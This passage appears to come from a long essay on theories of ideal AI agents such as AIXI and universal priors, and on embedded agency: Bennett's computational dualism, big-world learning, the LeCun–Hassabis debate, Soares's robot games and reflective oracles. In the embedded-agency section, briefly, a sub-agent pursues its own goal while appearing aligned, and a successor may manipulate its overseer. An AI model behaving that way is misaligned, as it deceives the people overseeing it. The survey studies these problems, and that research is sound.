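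### Bennett's charge of computational dualism

Michael Timothy Bennett argues that AIXI's dependence on a machine comes from a mistake about software in general. His *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) compares the idea of an intelligent program with Descartes's idea of a mind that is separate from the body and acts on it through the pineal gland. In this comparison, the program is the mind and the hardware that interprets it is the gland.

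Bennett writes the situation as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is a program, $f_2$ is its interpreter and $f_3$ is the world. He argues that success depends on how the interpreter interprets the program, so a claim that $f_1$ alone is the most intelligent program has no objective meaning. He accepts that changing the interpreter makes little difference to prediction, and his objection is about agents that act.

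Bennett proposes to describe a mind as part of its environment, through the inputs and outputs of a physical system. He would also replace simplicity with a measure he calls weakness. Of all the policies that fit the examples so far, the learner should choose the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. The number of possibilities a policy leaves open depends on what the policy does and, unlike its length, doesn't change with the language it is written in.

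Bennett proves that this choice is optimal if all tasks are equally likely. He defends this assumption by arguing that unequal weights would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. But equal weights are also an assumption, and the no-free-lunch theorems show how much can depend on the choice of weights. His measure also requires a "vocabulary", a set of statements about the world that the system's hardware can express. Changing the vocabulary changes which tasks exist and how many possibilities each policy leaves open.

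So Bennett has moved the choice from the universal machine to the vocabulary. This still helps a researcher who studies a particular physical system, because the system's hardware determines the vocabulary, whereas nothing in the world determines AIXI's universal machine. But his upper bound on intelligence then depends on the system's body, and to compare systems with different bodies he has to assume a vocabulary that includes everything, which he says nobody could build.

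### Can the definition be repaired?

Defenders of the general ideal could respond to the dogmatic prior by allowing only natural universal machines. Few people would choose a machine that makes the agent expect endless punishment for disobeying an arbitrary policy $P$. But it is hard to define "natural" without relying on taste. One proposal requires that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs only about 5 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs when the threshold is 0.05. Translation in the other direction takes little more than a description of the standard machine and of $P$, which is short if $P$ is "do nothing". The requirement therefore allows some of the worst cases, and somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

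In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a weight for each universal machine that didn't depend on anyone's choice. He imagined jumping at random from one machine to another, with shorter translators making a jump more likely, and looked for the long-run share of time spent on each machine, which would be its weight. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no stable set of shares exists.

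Without a natural choice of universal Turing machine, no single agent is best across all computable environments. Each universal prior still has a best policy, and researchers can prove theorems that hold for all of these priors, such as the bound on prediction errors. The dogmatic prior therefore weakens the claim that AIXI is *the* ideal agent much more than it weakens the case for studying agents like AIXI.

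Another repair is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploration to a Bayesian planner like AIXI, and it meets the weak long-run standard no matter which universal machine defines its prior. But as Leike and Hutter point out, BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

This problem would remain under any definition. The agent with two levers described earlier settled for half a point each time because it feared the lever it had never tried. In one world, the untried lever gives a full point every time, forever; in another, it ends all reward forever. Pulling it at once is the best policy in the first world and the worst in the second, and the agent can't find out which world it is in without pulling it. No agent can therefore do as well as possible in every environment of a class that contains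 both worlds, such as the class of all computable environments.

The environments that copy an agent to defeat it are a less serious problem. Lattimore and Hutter observe that such an environment is about as complex as the agent itself, and that a world that isn't hostile has no particular reason to contain one. They make an exception for worlds that contain other learning agents, where each side may have to become more and more complex to keep up with the other. These results rule out a computable agent that succeeds in every environment, but they leave open whether one could succeed in some extremely large class of environments.

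That suggests a third repair, which is to consider a smaller class of environments instead of all of them. Leike and Hutter note that their negative result doesn't apply to one important class, ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and the agent can always get back to any state it has left. If the agent also looks further ahead as time passes, the Bayesian policy for this class learns to act optimally in every environment in the class. The agent can recover from any mistake, so it can eventually correct a bad prior.

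A theorist who adopts this class has a well-defined ideal and a strong theorem about it. But to apply the theorem here, the theorist has to argue that our world is close enough to ergodic, and that is the kind of claim about the actual world that DragonGod wanted the theory to start from. Our world may be close enough for many everyday tasks, since a program that loses a game of chess can start another. The theorem assumes that every mistake can be undone, though, so it doesn't cover the mistakes that AI safety researchers most want to prevent, such as those that kill people.

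## What generality costs in the world we have

An agent prepared for every computable world may do worse in the actual world than an agent built for it. Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated this disadvantage under Wei Dai's post *Frequentist Magic vs. Bayesian Magic*, which recommends the universal prior.

Wei Dai describes a machine that makes biased coins. Each coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, and a guesser sees one toss of each coin before naming its favoured side. Someone who always names the side that came up will be right 90% of the time, however the machine works. But this person will never notice if the machine makes only coins that favour heads. Someone with the universal prior will notice this, or any other computable pattern.

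One reader proposed judging human rationality against AIXI-tl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on time and program length. A critic replied that AIXI-tl is optimal only on average over all computable environments, and that every animal outperforms it in this one because animals are born with implicit knowledge of their surroundings. The critic said this is why Hutter isn't running the program and outwitting everyone. The critic also argued that nobody should want the best average over all computable environments if it means doing worse in this one, "which it almost certainly does".

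A defender of AIXI-tl suggested an easy repair, giving the agent all of humanity's past observations so that it would be the best agent on average over the computable environments that fit our history. The critic agreed in principle but thought this would be very hard to do. Such an agent stores knowledge only as expectations about its future inputs, so it would receive the sentence "light is waves" as a string of characters and have to work out what they referred to. The defender thought the format hardly mattered, since learning any format adds a fixed overhead, and proposed feeding in the raw Internet Archive. The critic eventually conceded that the agent would draw better inferences than humans if it had enough knowledge in a form it could use, but still held that somebody would have to do much of the intellectual work first.

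Another commenter favored generality because inborn assumptions, though suited to everyday human life and many of the places where people want robots to work, make quantum mechanics and relativity seem paradoxical. The commenter stopped finding these theories paradoxical after no longer assuming that the universe had to be spatial or temporal in the familiar way, and assuming only that it was computational. But physicists with ordinary human brains discovered both theories, so our inborn assumptions can't have ruled them out completely.

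### A thousand bits or twenty

The bound on prediction errors makes the disagreement more exact. A Bayesian predictor's total log-loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true world by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is the prior weight of that world. Suppose the shortest program for our world is 1,000 bits long.

| Prior | Weight of the true world | Limit on total extra loss |
|---|---|---|
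| Universal | about $2^{-1000}$ | about 1,000 bits |
| Suited to this world | $2^{-20}$ | 20 bits |
| Half universal, half suited | just over $2^{-21}$ | 21 bits |
| Rules out the true world | 0 | none |

The universal prior can therefore lead to up to 980 bits more loss than the suited one. That hardly matters over a million predictions. But if all of it falls on the first thousand yes-or-no predictions, it averages nearly a bit each, and the predictor does about as badly as a coin toss. So a general prior is worst for an agent that has to perform well from the start, such as a newborn animal.

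A prior that assigns the true world zero probability can do far more damage. A forecaster who is certain that a two-headed coin is fair will still give heads a probability of one half after a million tosses, having lost one bit of log score on each.

The defender's repair is to give the universal predictor old observations first. As evidence comes in, its weight for the true world tends to rise, and its expected future extra loss is at most $\log_2$ of one over the current weight. Once the weight has risen from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-20}$, the universal predictor has the same 20-bit limit as the suited one. For the weight to rise that far, the predictor's loss on the data must have been 980 bits greater than if it had used the true world's probabilities. The general agent still has to make these mistakes, but with old observations it can make them on records, where they do no harm.

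The suited prior's 980-bit advantage also needs a source, which for animals was evolution. The defender observed that evolution can discover only a few bits in each generation, and that a genome and its cell hold at most a few gigabytes. This limits how far an ideal universal predictor could fall behind an animal. If some program of $G$ bits makes the same predictions as the newborn animal, the universal mixture gives that program a weight of at least about $2^{-G}$, so the mixture's total loss can exceed the animal's by at most about $G$ bits. Three gigabytes is 24 billion bits, so this bound doesn't guarantee that the predictor would learn fast enough for an animal that has to find food this week.

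The half-and-half prior in the table suggests that a predictor hardly has to choose between breadth and fit. Mixing in the universal prior adds at most one bit to the suited predictor's loss. If the suited prior excludes the true world, the mixture limits the loss to about 1,001 bits, whereas the suited prior alone would set no limit. A predictor more confident in the suited prior could give the universal prior a weight of only 1%, which would add about 0.015 bits to the suited prior's limit and 6.6 bits to the universal prior's.

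The mixed prior is itself a universal prior. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that choosing programs from almost any computable distribution, instead of by fair coin tosses, still gives the universal prior of some universal machine, as long as every program has some chance of being chosen. So the critic's "almost certainly" is wrong for an ideal predictor, which can be universal and still start with everything people know about this world. The mixture offers less protection to an agent that has to act, because the dogmatic version of AIXI also gave 5% of its weight to an ordinary universal mixture and still never tried anything new.

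### The price of searching

These limits on loss assume a predictor that can weigh every program at once. A machine that tried all 1,000-bit programs one after another would have to try $2^{1000}$ of them, or about $10^{301}$. At a billion billion programs a second, this would take about $10^{283}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. If the suited prior spreads its weight evenly over about a million candidates, a machine that tried a thousand a second would finish in about 17 minutes. Each candidate may still be 1,000 bits long, but the suited prior saves time because it encodes which million are worth trying.

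Some programs also never stop running, and no general method can identify them all. One commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested setting a maximum program size and waiting as long as the slowest program within that limit takes to stop, ignoring those that never do. Another found that for Turing machines with only ten states, the number of steps exceeds a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below.

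The universal half of the mixed prior adds only one bit to the loss but accounts for almost all of the computation. There is no reason to leave it out if computing power is unlimited, but a real computer can include only a tiny part of it. The choice between a maximally general agent and one suited to our world therefore depends mainly on computational limits, which unbounded analysis ignores.

Practical learning methods don't try programs one at a time, and whether they can find good hypotheses with little compute depends on the problems they are applied to. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural networks fit that structure well. Sequences with close to the maximum Kolmogorov complexity are extremely uncommon in practice. If this is right, a broad learner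 can work with a practical amount of compute here, because the simple hypotheses that the universal prior favours are also ones that networks tend to find. That would strengthen the case for general agents, but it depends on an observation about this world.

### A world bigger than the agent

A program that describes the world might be quite short. In the *Marcus Hutter* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter points out that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are simple, elegant theories that describe virtually everything. He adds that they are all computable in a sense, but very hard to compute.

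A short program can produce a world far too large for any agent to store. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule fits in a few lines of code, yet with the right starting pattern the grid can simulate any computer. An agent that knew the rule would still not know which cells were black a thousand rows away, and even if it did, it might not have enough memory to record them all.

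Some researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, start from what Javed and Sutton call the big world hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't learn everything once and then stop, so it has to keep deciding what to remember and what to forget.

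For example, suppose a world has 100 regions, and an agent spends 1,000 steps in each but has room to remember how to behave in only one. An agent that learns the first region perfectly and then stops learning does well 1% of the time. An agent that spends the first 50 steps in each new region learning how to behave there, overwriting what it knew before, does well 95% of the time. An agent that tried to store all 100 regions would also do worse than this.

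Researchers usually study such problems by limiting the agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that these limits can be arbitrary, and that they prevent researchers from improving an agent by making it larger. They instead model the agent as a finite patch of cells, with inputs and outputs, inside an environment like the Game of Life. The environment's rules carry out the agent's computation. However large the patch grows, the environment has more capacity. AIXI's unbounded capacity frees it from this limit but also makes it impossible for any computer to run.

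Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal called interactivity. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but still predictable from its past experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. Their experiments measured how much lower an agent's prediction error was when it kept learning than when it stopped. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind most modern AI, had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew. Interactivity rewards continued adaptation by definition, so we would expect agents to need continued learning to do well. The failure of the nonlinear networks is more informative, because it suggests that standard methods may not give an agent the adaptability that a big world requires.

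A world bigger than one's memory is less of a problem if memory grows quickly enough. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves that if a decision maker's finite memory grows faster than the complexity of the world, its learning approaches what an ideal Bayesian could achieve. If memory grows no faster, then under the paper's assumptions learning eventually gets worse, even though the decision maker has more memory than before. Suppose the number of possible states of the world rises from 100 to 10,000. A learner whose memory rises from 1,000 units to a million goes from 10 units per state to 100. If its memory rises only to 50,000, it has 5 units per state and is worse off than before.

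*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. One reason is that deep networks tend to learn simple functions that explain their data, and larger networks should have fewer such functions available to them. If networks do converge in this way, an agent trained on a broad enough range of simulated worlds might learn the function that generates reality, and then act well in the real world without further training.

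Both hypotheses could be true, though researchers often treat them as rivals. Large networks might learn the same laws of the world and still lack the capacity to store most of its facts, just as an agent can know the rule of the Game of Life without knowing the state of every cell. An agent would then need little capacity to cover general laws but a lot to cover particular facts. A sensible agent in such a world could learn about almost anything but would know only a little of it at any time.

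### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much universality a neural network can learn. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 cells of memory. They then trained networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. They compared five network designs, each in three sizes. Training took 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million in all.

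Nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictor, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a loose upper limit on its loss as a benchmark. They calculated this limit from the program that generated each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, although they weren't given the programs. Larger networks generally did better than smaller ones, and networks of every size did worse on sequences from longer programs.

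In a separate test, the networks learned sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Researchers know the best possible predictor for these sources and can run it. Transformers are the design behind current language models, and the largest one tested matched this predictor almost exactly. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce a Bayesian mixture. But when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the Transformers failed, and an older design called the LSTM did best. Solomonoff's guarantee holds for sequences of any length, so a network that fails on longer ones has not learned what makes his predictor universal.

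Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on random programs helped models with 15 human-designed tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They call the transfer remarkable, but they report only "a small increase" in accuracy, and only for the Transformers. They acknowledge that random programs rarely resemble anything people want done. Random sampling could in principle produce a program that prints the works of Shakespeare, but it almost never would.

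If all seven instructions are equally likely, 64 million random programs will include any particular nine-instruction program once or twice on average, while a particular 20-instruction program has less than one chance in a billion of appearing at all. In practice, then, training on a broad class means training mostly on its simplest members, though a network can still learn general patterns from short programs and apply them to longer ones.

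To remedy this, Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest making useful programs more common. For their language, a different sampling method produced 137 times as many interesting programs. Their theorem guarantees that such a method preserves universality if every program keeps some chance of being selected. They also want to mix the outputs with the books, code and conversations that developers already use for training, which suit human tasks because people wrote them. This is a practical form of the half-and-half prior, since it adds data about this world to a project that started from the most general predictor possible.

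Li and Teng provide a theoretical reason to expect broad training data to help. Suppose a predictor comes within $\eta$ bits of the ideal loss on its training tasks, and people then use it on a different mix of tasks. If no task is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training, the average prediction error is at most of the order of

$$\log_2 C + C\eta .$$

Suppose $\eta$ is a thousandth of a bit. If a family of tasks made up a millionth of the training mix but makes up everything people ask for, $C$ is a million and the expression is about 1,020. If synthetic data had raised that family's share to 1%, $C$ would be 100 and the expression about 6.7. Li and Teng say this gives a rationale for adding the outputs of random programs to real-world data. It doesn't establish how much those outputs improve the prediction of real text, because random programs may do little to increase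 the share of the tasks that matter.

### Does general intelligence exist?

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about the same issue in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

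LeCun gave chess as an example, saying humans are terrible at it because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747. This is a good reply to the charge of narrowness because it shows that abilities suited to one way of life can carry over to very different ones. But chess, science and aircraft all belong to the same physical world as hunting, so they are not evidence of competence across computable worlds.

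Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he said that the architecture of a general system could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI foundation models are approximately Turing machines.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong for any single learner, because Legg proved that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it fails to predict. Hassabis may have meant only that for each learnable thing, some system with that architecture could learn it. Even this weaker claim puts no limit on the time or memory that learning would take, so it doesn't address LeCun's point about chess.

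In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and three co-authors develop his side of the argument. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, finite memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

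They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to one that concentrates on a few. This assumes the system divides its energy about equally. It could instead give half its energy to the first task, a quarter to the second, and so on, which leaves a fixed share for every task. The universal prior divides its weight in a similar way. But a task that takes 1,000 bits to describe would get a share of about $2^{-1000}$, so the conclusion still holds for complex tasks.

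Their further claim, that a specialised system can gain more than one that has to cover "additional unrelated tasks", depends on the tasks being unrelated. When tasks have much in common, training on one can improve performance on another. Li and Teng note that a single language model can translate, write code and reason about mathematics without retraining for each task. This would be hard to explain if each skill used up capacity that the others needed.

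Goldfeder and colleagues support specialisation with evidence from biology and economics. An organism that can live in many environments carries genes suited to several of them, but never the ideal combination for any one. In markets, firms that fall below the necessary standard disappear. Researchers who study actual-world agents are interested in these selection pressures, which don't always favour narrowness, because an organism whose surroundings keep changing may need breadth to survive.

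The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose is also quite broad. They want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, and can take on useful tasks humans can't do. They would judge it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. To learn quickly, it would need strong assumptions about the world, which they suggest it could acquire by predicting raw data and building a model of its surroundings. They use a different name, but their goal is close to what Hassabis calls general intelligence, with "important" in place of "computable". It's also a better target for research on actual-world agents than a collection of fixed skills, since a fixed skill can become useless when the world changes.

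Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can be useful even if no agent reaches the top of the scale, because it ranks weak agents as well as strong ones. This weakens the case of critics who reject the definition as unfeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. The critics' complaint that the measure is hard to turn into a test is more serious, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged it themselves.

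### Measuring adaptation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC series of benchmarks, takes a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given scope of tasks. The measure adjusts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far it has to generalise. Chollet is interested in the scope of human-like intelligence, which he says is general only in a limited sense.

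Under Chollet's definition, the predictor with the 20-bit limit in the earlier comparison would not count as more intelligent than the one with the 1,000-bit limit, because it started with a 980-bit advantage. Competence in worlds outside the chosen scope would not earn extra credit either. Chollet's measure therefore separates how well an agent learns from how well its assumptions happen to fit, unlike a simple count of prediction errors.

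Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but this objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is limited to a class of environments. Chollet's definition covers a smaller class, and he states what it is. His harder problem is deciding which tasks belong in it, since an AI may need to do things that no human has tried.

Testing the argument under Wei Dai's post would require an experiment that none of these researchers has reported. Researchers would give two agents the same computing power and the same amount of data, train one for breadth and the other for this world, and compare them in this world and in worlds new to both. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained predictors, which can't do damage by guessing wrongly, so their tests don't measure the harm an agent with the wrong assumptions could do by taking an irreversible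 action in the real world.

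## Whether a theory of the ideal carries over to limited agents inside the world

The bounds on prediction error assume that the predictor is separate from the world it predicts, which no real agent is. A robot's computer runs on the same physics as everything around it, so other things can read its memory, copy it, heat it or smash it. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent embedded, and they use two characters to explain how it differs from a separate one.

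AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, a hypothetical person playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect him. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can alter her own mind.

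### Why AIXI cannot be part of its own environment

AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is uncomputable. No program could simulate a world that contained a working AIXI, so none of AIXI's hypotheses would match that world. The bounded version, AIXI-tl, has the same problem. It considers programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle, but it needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. Even if $l$ is only 20, AIXI-tl takes about a million times as long as any program it considers is allowed to run, so none of them can run long enough to simulate it.

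AIXI's formula also assumes that the agent stays outside the world. AIXI plans as if the same calculation will still be choosing its actions at the last step, and the formula has no term for the environment changing how the agent chooses. AIXI can still consider worlds in which its actions stop having any effect after an anvil lands on a particular machine, and worlds that contain a close, computable imitation of itself. But it would need to give these worlds enough weight before the anvil falls, because it can't learn anything once the machine running it is destroyed.

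In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among an agent's hypotheses. The derivation of the $K(\mu)$-bit bound uses this assumption in its first line, which requires the true environment $\mu$ to be one of the terms in the mixture. An embedded agent is too small to store or run a complete and accurate model of its world, so the derivation doesn't apply to it.

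### Four problems for an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant sort the consequences into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They stress that these are connected parts of one problem.

Decision theory is difficult for Emmy because she will take only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about her world. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and pick the press with the best result. If Emmy can predict her own behaviour, she gives probability zero to every action she won't take, and calculating what would follow from one of those actions means dividing zero by zero.

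Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take either \$5 or \$10 and wants only money, yet can end up taking the \$5. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it proves that taking the \$5 pays more, it takes the \$5. If it finds no such proof, it takes the \$10. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get nothing". It would then take the \$5, making the first half of the statement true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the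 \$5. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the reasoning contains no logical error.

The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can represent the world with a model much smaller than the world. The agent has to reason with rules whose consequences it hasn't worked out, and switch between rough and detailed models of the same thing. It may also discover that its goal was defined in terms of objects the world doesn't contain, as when the diamond maker learns about subatomic particles.

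Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. The original agent starts with all the power because it decides what to build, but it can't check everything its successor will think. Löb's theorem is also an obstacle to consistently trusting a more powerful reasoning system. The successor has to learn its goals from a less intelligent agent that is easy to manipulate and may describe the world in the wrong terms.

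Subsystem alignment concerns an agent's own parts. An agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that look like ordinary ways to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it. Such parts can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich enough set of programs finds one that pursues its own goal and has a reason to appear aligned.

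### A game that AIXI-tl always loses

Soares devised a simple game, with two cells and five steps, to show that these omissions matter. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth \$1, and a robot called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth \$100. Rob's score is the value of whatever cargo the robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega will drop its cargo on the third step, but only if it is certain that Rob will drop his at the same time. Omega can read Rob's program but can't simulate it, so it checks whether the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a particular, very simple routine. To win, Rob moves right, writes that routine into those registers, drops the \$1, picks up the \$100 and returns to the left cell.

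If Rob's machine runs AIXI-tl, he never gets the \$100. AIXI-tl controls the register that holds its next action, but none of its actions can change the registers that hold its own program. Making it larger or letting it play the game repeatedly doesn't help. Hutter's claim that AIXI-tl is superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and space therefore fails when the agents are physically part of the world.

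Critics replied that the winning program wins because its programmer knew the rules. A general learner that could overwrite its own code would probably destroy itself before it discovered what Omega wanted. For example, if each of the eight registers had ten possible contents and Omega accepted only one combination, the learner would have a hundred million combinations to try, and any wrong one might erase it.

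Another critic proposed a way for AIXI-tl to win. A designer could run it on a protected virtual machine, treat each of its outputs as a temporary program for the robot, and restore AIXI-tl from a backup after the program finishes. Rewriting the robot would then be an ordinary action whose effects AIXI-tl could learn. This works by putting AIXI-tl back outside the part of the world it changes. The designer still has to keep the backup somewhere that nothing can damage and that Omega doesn't object to.

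In a second game by Soares, which doesn't require anyone to read code, Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each. If Rob exploits while Omega cooperates, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets nothing. If Omega defects, they get 1 each. Rob can exploit only after a long calculation, which heats his machine, and Omega defects whenever it detects the heat. An agent that understood this would stop calculating and get 2 points. AIXI-tl works through an enormous number of programs before every action, so its machine heats up, Omega defects, and it gets 1 point.

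These examples involve both ignorance and a flaw in the model. A learner able to rewrite itself would probably lose its first games out of ignorance, which experience should reduce. But AIXI-tl is as certain to lose the thousandth game as the first, because the model leaves out some of the agent's effects on the world. The games don't establish that another general learner would do better, because Soares's winning program is a fixed routine, and he didn't know how to give AIXI-tl control of its own code without losing the properties that made it attractive.

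### Attempts to put the ideal inside the world

Wyeth and Hutter looked for theorems about such failures. Their main negative result, described earlier, is that an AIXI variant that predicts its actions and observations together can fail to learn an environment that only echoes its actions. They did not prove that AIXI neglects its hardware or loses games like Soares's.

The variant expects something like a computable process to produce its actions, but it chooses them by a maximisation that no such process can carry out. Its own behaviour therefore falls outside its hypotheses, even if the rest of the world does not. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about what those actions would be, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

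Each action also changes the variant's beliefs about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one in which the world is rich and one in which it is poor. The rich-world hypothesis predicts with 90% probability that the agent will go left, and the poor-world hypothesis with only 10%. Going left raises the weight of the rich world to 90%, although the action did nothing to make the world rich. The variant therefore follows a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news. Wyeth and Hutter mention a different mixture that weights each hypothesis only by how well it predicts observations given the actions. That mixture assigns every history at least as much probability as AIXI's usual mixture, up to a constant factor, so it does learn the echoing environment.

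Wyeth and Hutter also assess earlier repairs. The one they like best, reflective AIXI, gives the agent and its environments access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. AIXI and its environments are then equally hard to compute, so a world that contains AIXI can be one of AIXI's hypotheses. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can keep revising its guesses at the oracle's answers until they settle on the right ones, though nobody can tell when that has happened. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it's unclear how it would treat an agent that improves itself.

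Meulemans and colleagues build a more ambitious theory in which an agent's hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. Their main obstacle is a circularity called the grain-of-truth problem. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might use, and each works out the best response to that list. One player's best response may not be on the other's list. Adding it changes the other player's best response, which may then be missing from the first player's list. Avoiding this circularity requires lists that already contain the best responses to themselves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor with the required property exists. This predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same inductor.

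The gain is clearest in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Under standard game theory, both players should betray. But an agent that predicts itself as part of the world can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's. If it thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability $q$, its expected score is $3q$ for cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ for betraying. Cooperating is better when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

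A preference for simple universes makes such beliefs more likely. If the agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing a second, unrelated program of the same length takes another 1,000 bits, but describing a copy might take a 10-bit instruction. The copy then has a prior weight of about one in a thousand, compared with $2^{-1000}$ for any particular unrelated program. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

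They also prove that their agents' play converges to a kind of equilibrium in which every agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Convergence to an equilibrium that reflects the agents' true similarities requires further conditions. The case for cooperation also depends on accepting evidential decision theory, which defenders of causal decision theory reject because a player's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice.

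The Reflective Universal Inductor cannot be an ordinary program, because it can learn to predict any computable universe, and Legg's theorem shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. So although Meulemans and colleagues have removed the boundary between the agent and its world, their theory still requires unlimited computation.

### An agent made of bits

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring took the opposite approach and limited the agent, in two stages, to the computing power the world provides.

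They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, while a separate, unlimited computer still ran the code. At each step the agent proposes a program for its next step, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. No agent can then be as good as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and gives it no reward, while giving every other agent full reward. In Leike and Hutter's similar result, the environment can reward just one of two agents only after they have acted differently. Here it can do so even if they would always have acted the same way.

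Then Orseau and Ring removed the separate computer. Write $\pi_t$ for the bits that make up the agent at step $t$, $\rho$ for the probabilities with which the world turns one set of bits into the next, $u$ for the utility of a history and $\gamma_t$ for how much step $t$ counts. The value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

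This formula contains no actions or observations, because the world does everything. The only thing to choose is the agent's initial state, $\pi_1$, which can't exceed a fixed number of bits. The best agent is the one whose initial state has the highest value.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. A ten-by-ten square has $2^{100}$ possible initial states, or about $10^{30}$, and the ideal agent is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. It might do this by building a wall or by learning to dodge. Nobody has to decide in advance how the agent should reason about itself, since it will do so only as far as this helps the heart survive.

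The definition covers computation, self-modification and death in one equation. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Like bounded optimality, the definition identifies the best program without explaining what such programs have in common.

### Kosoy's middle position

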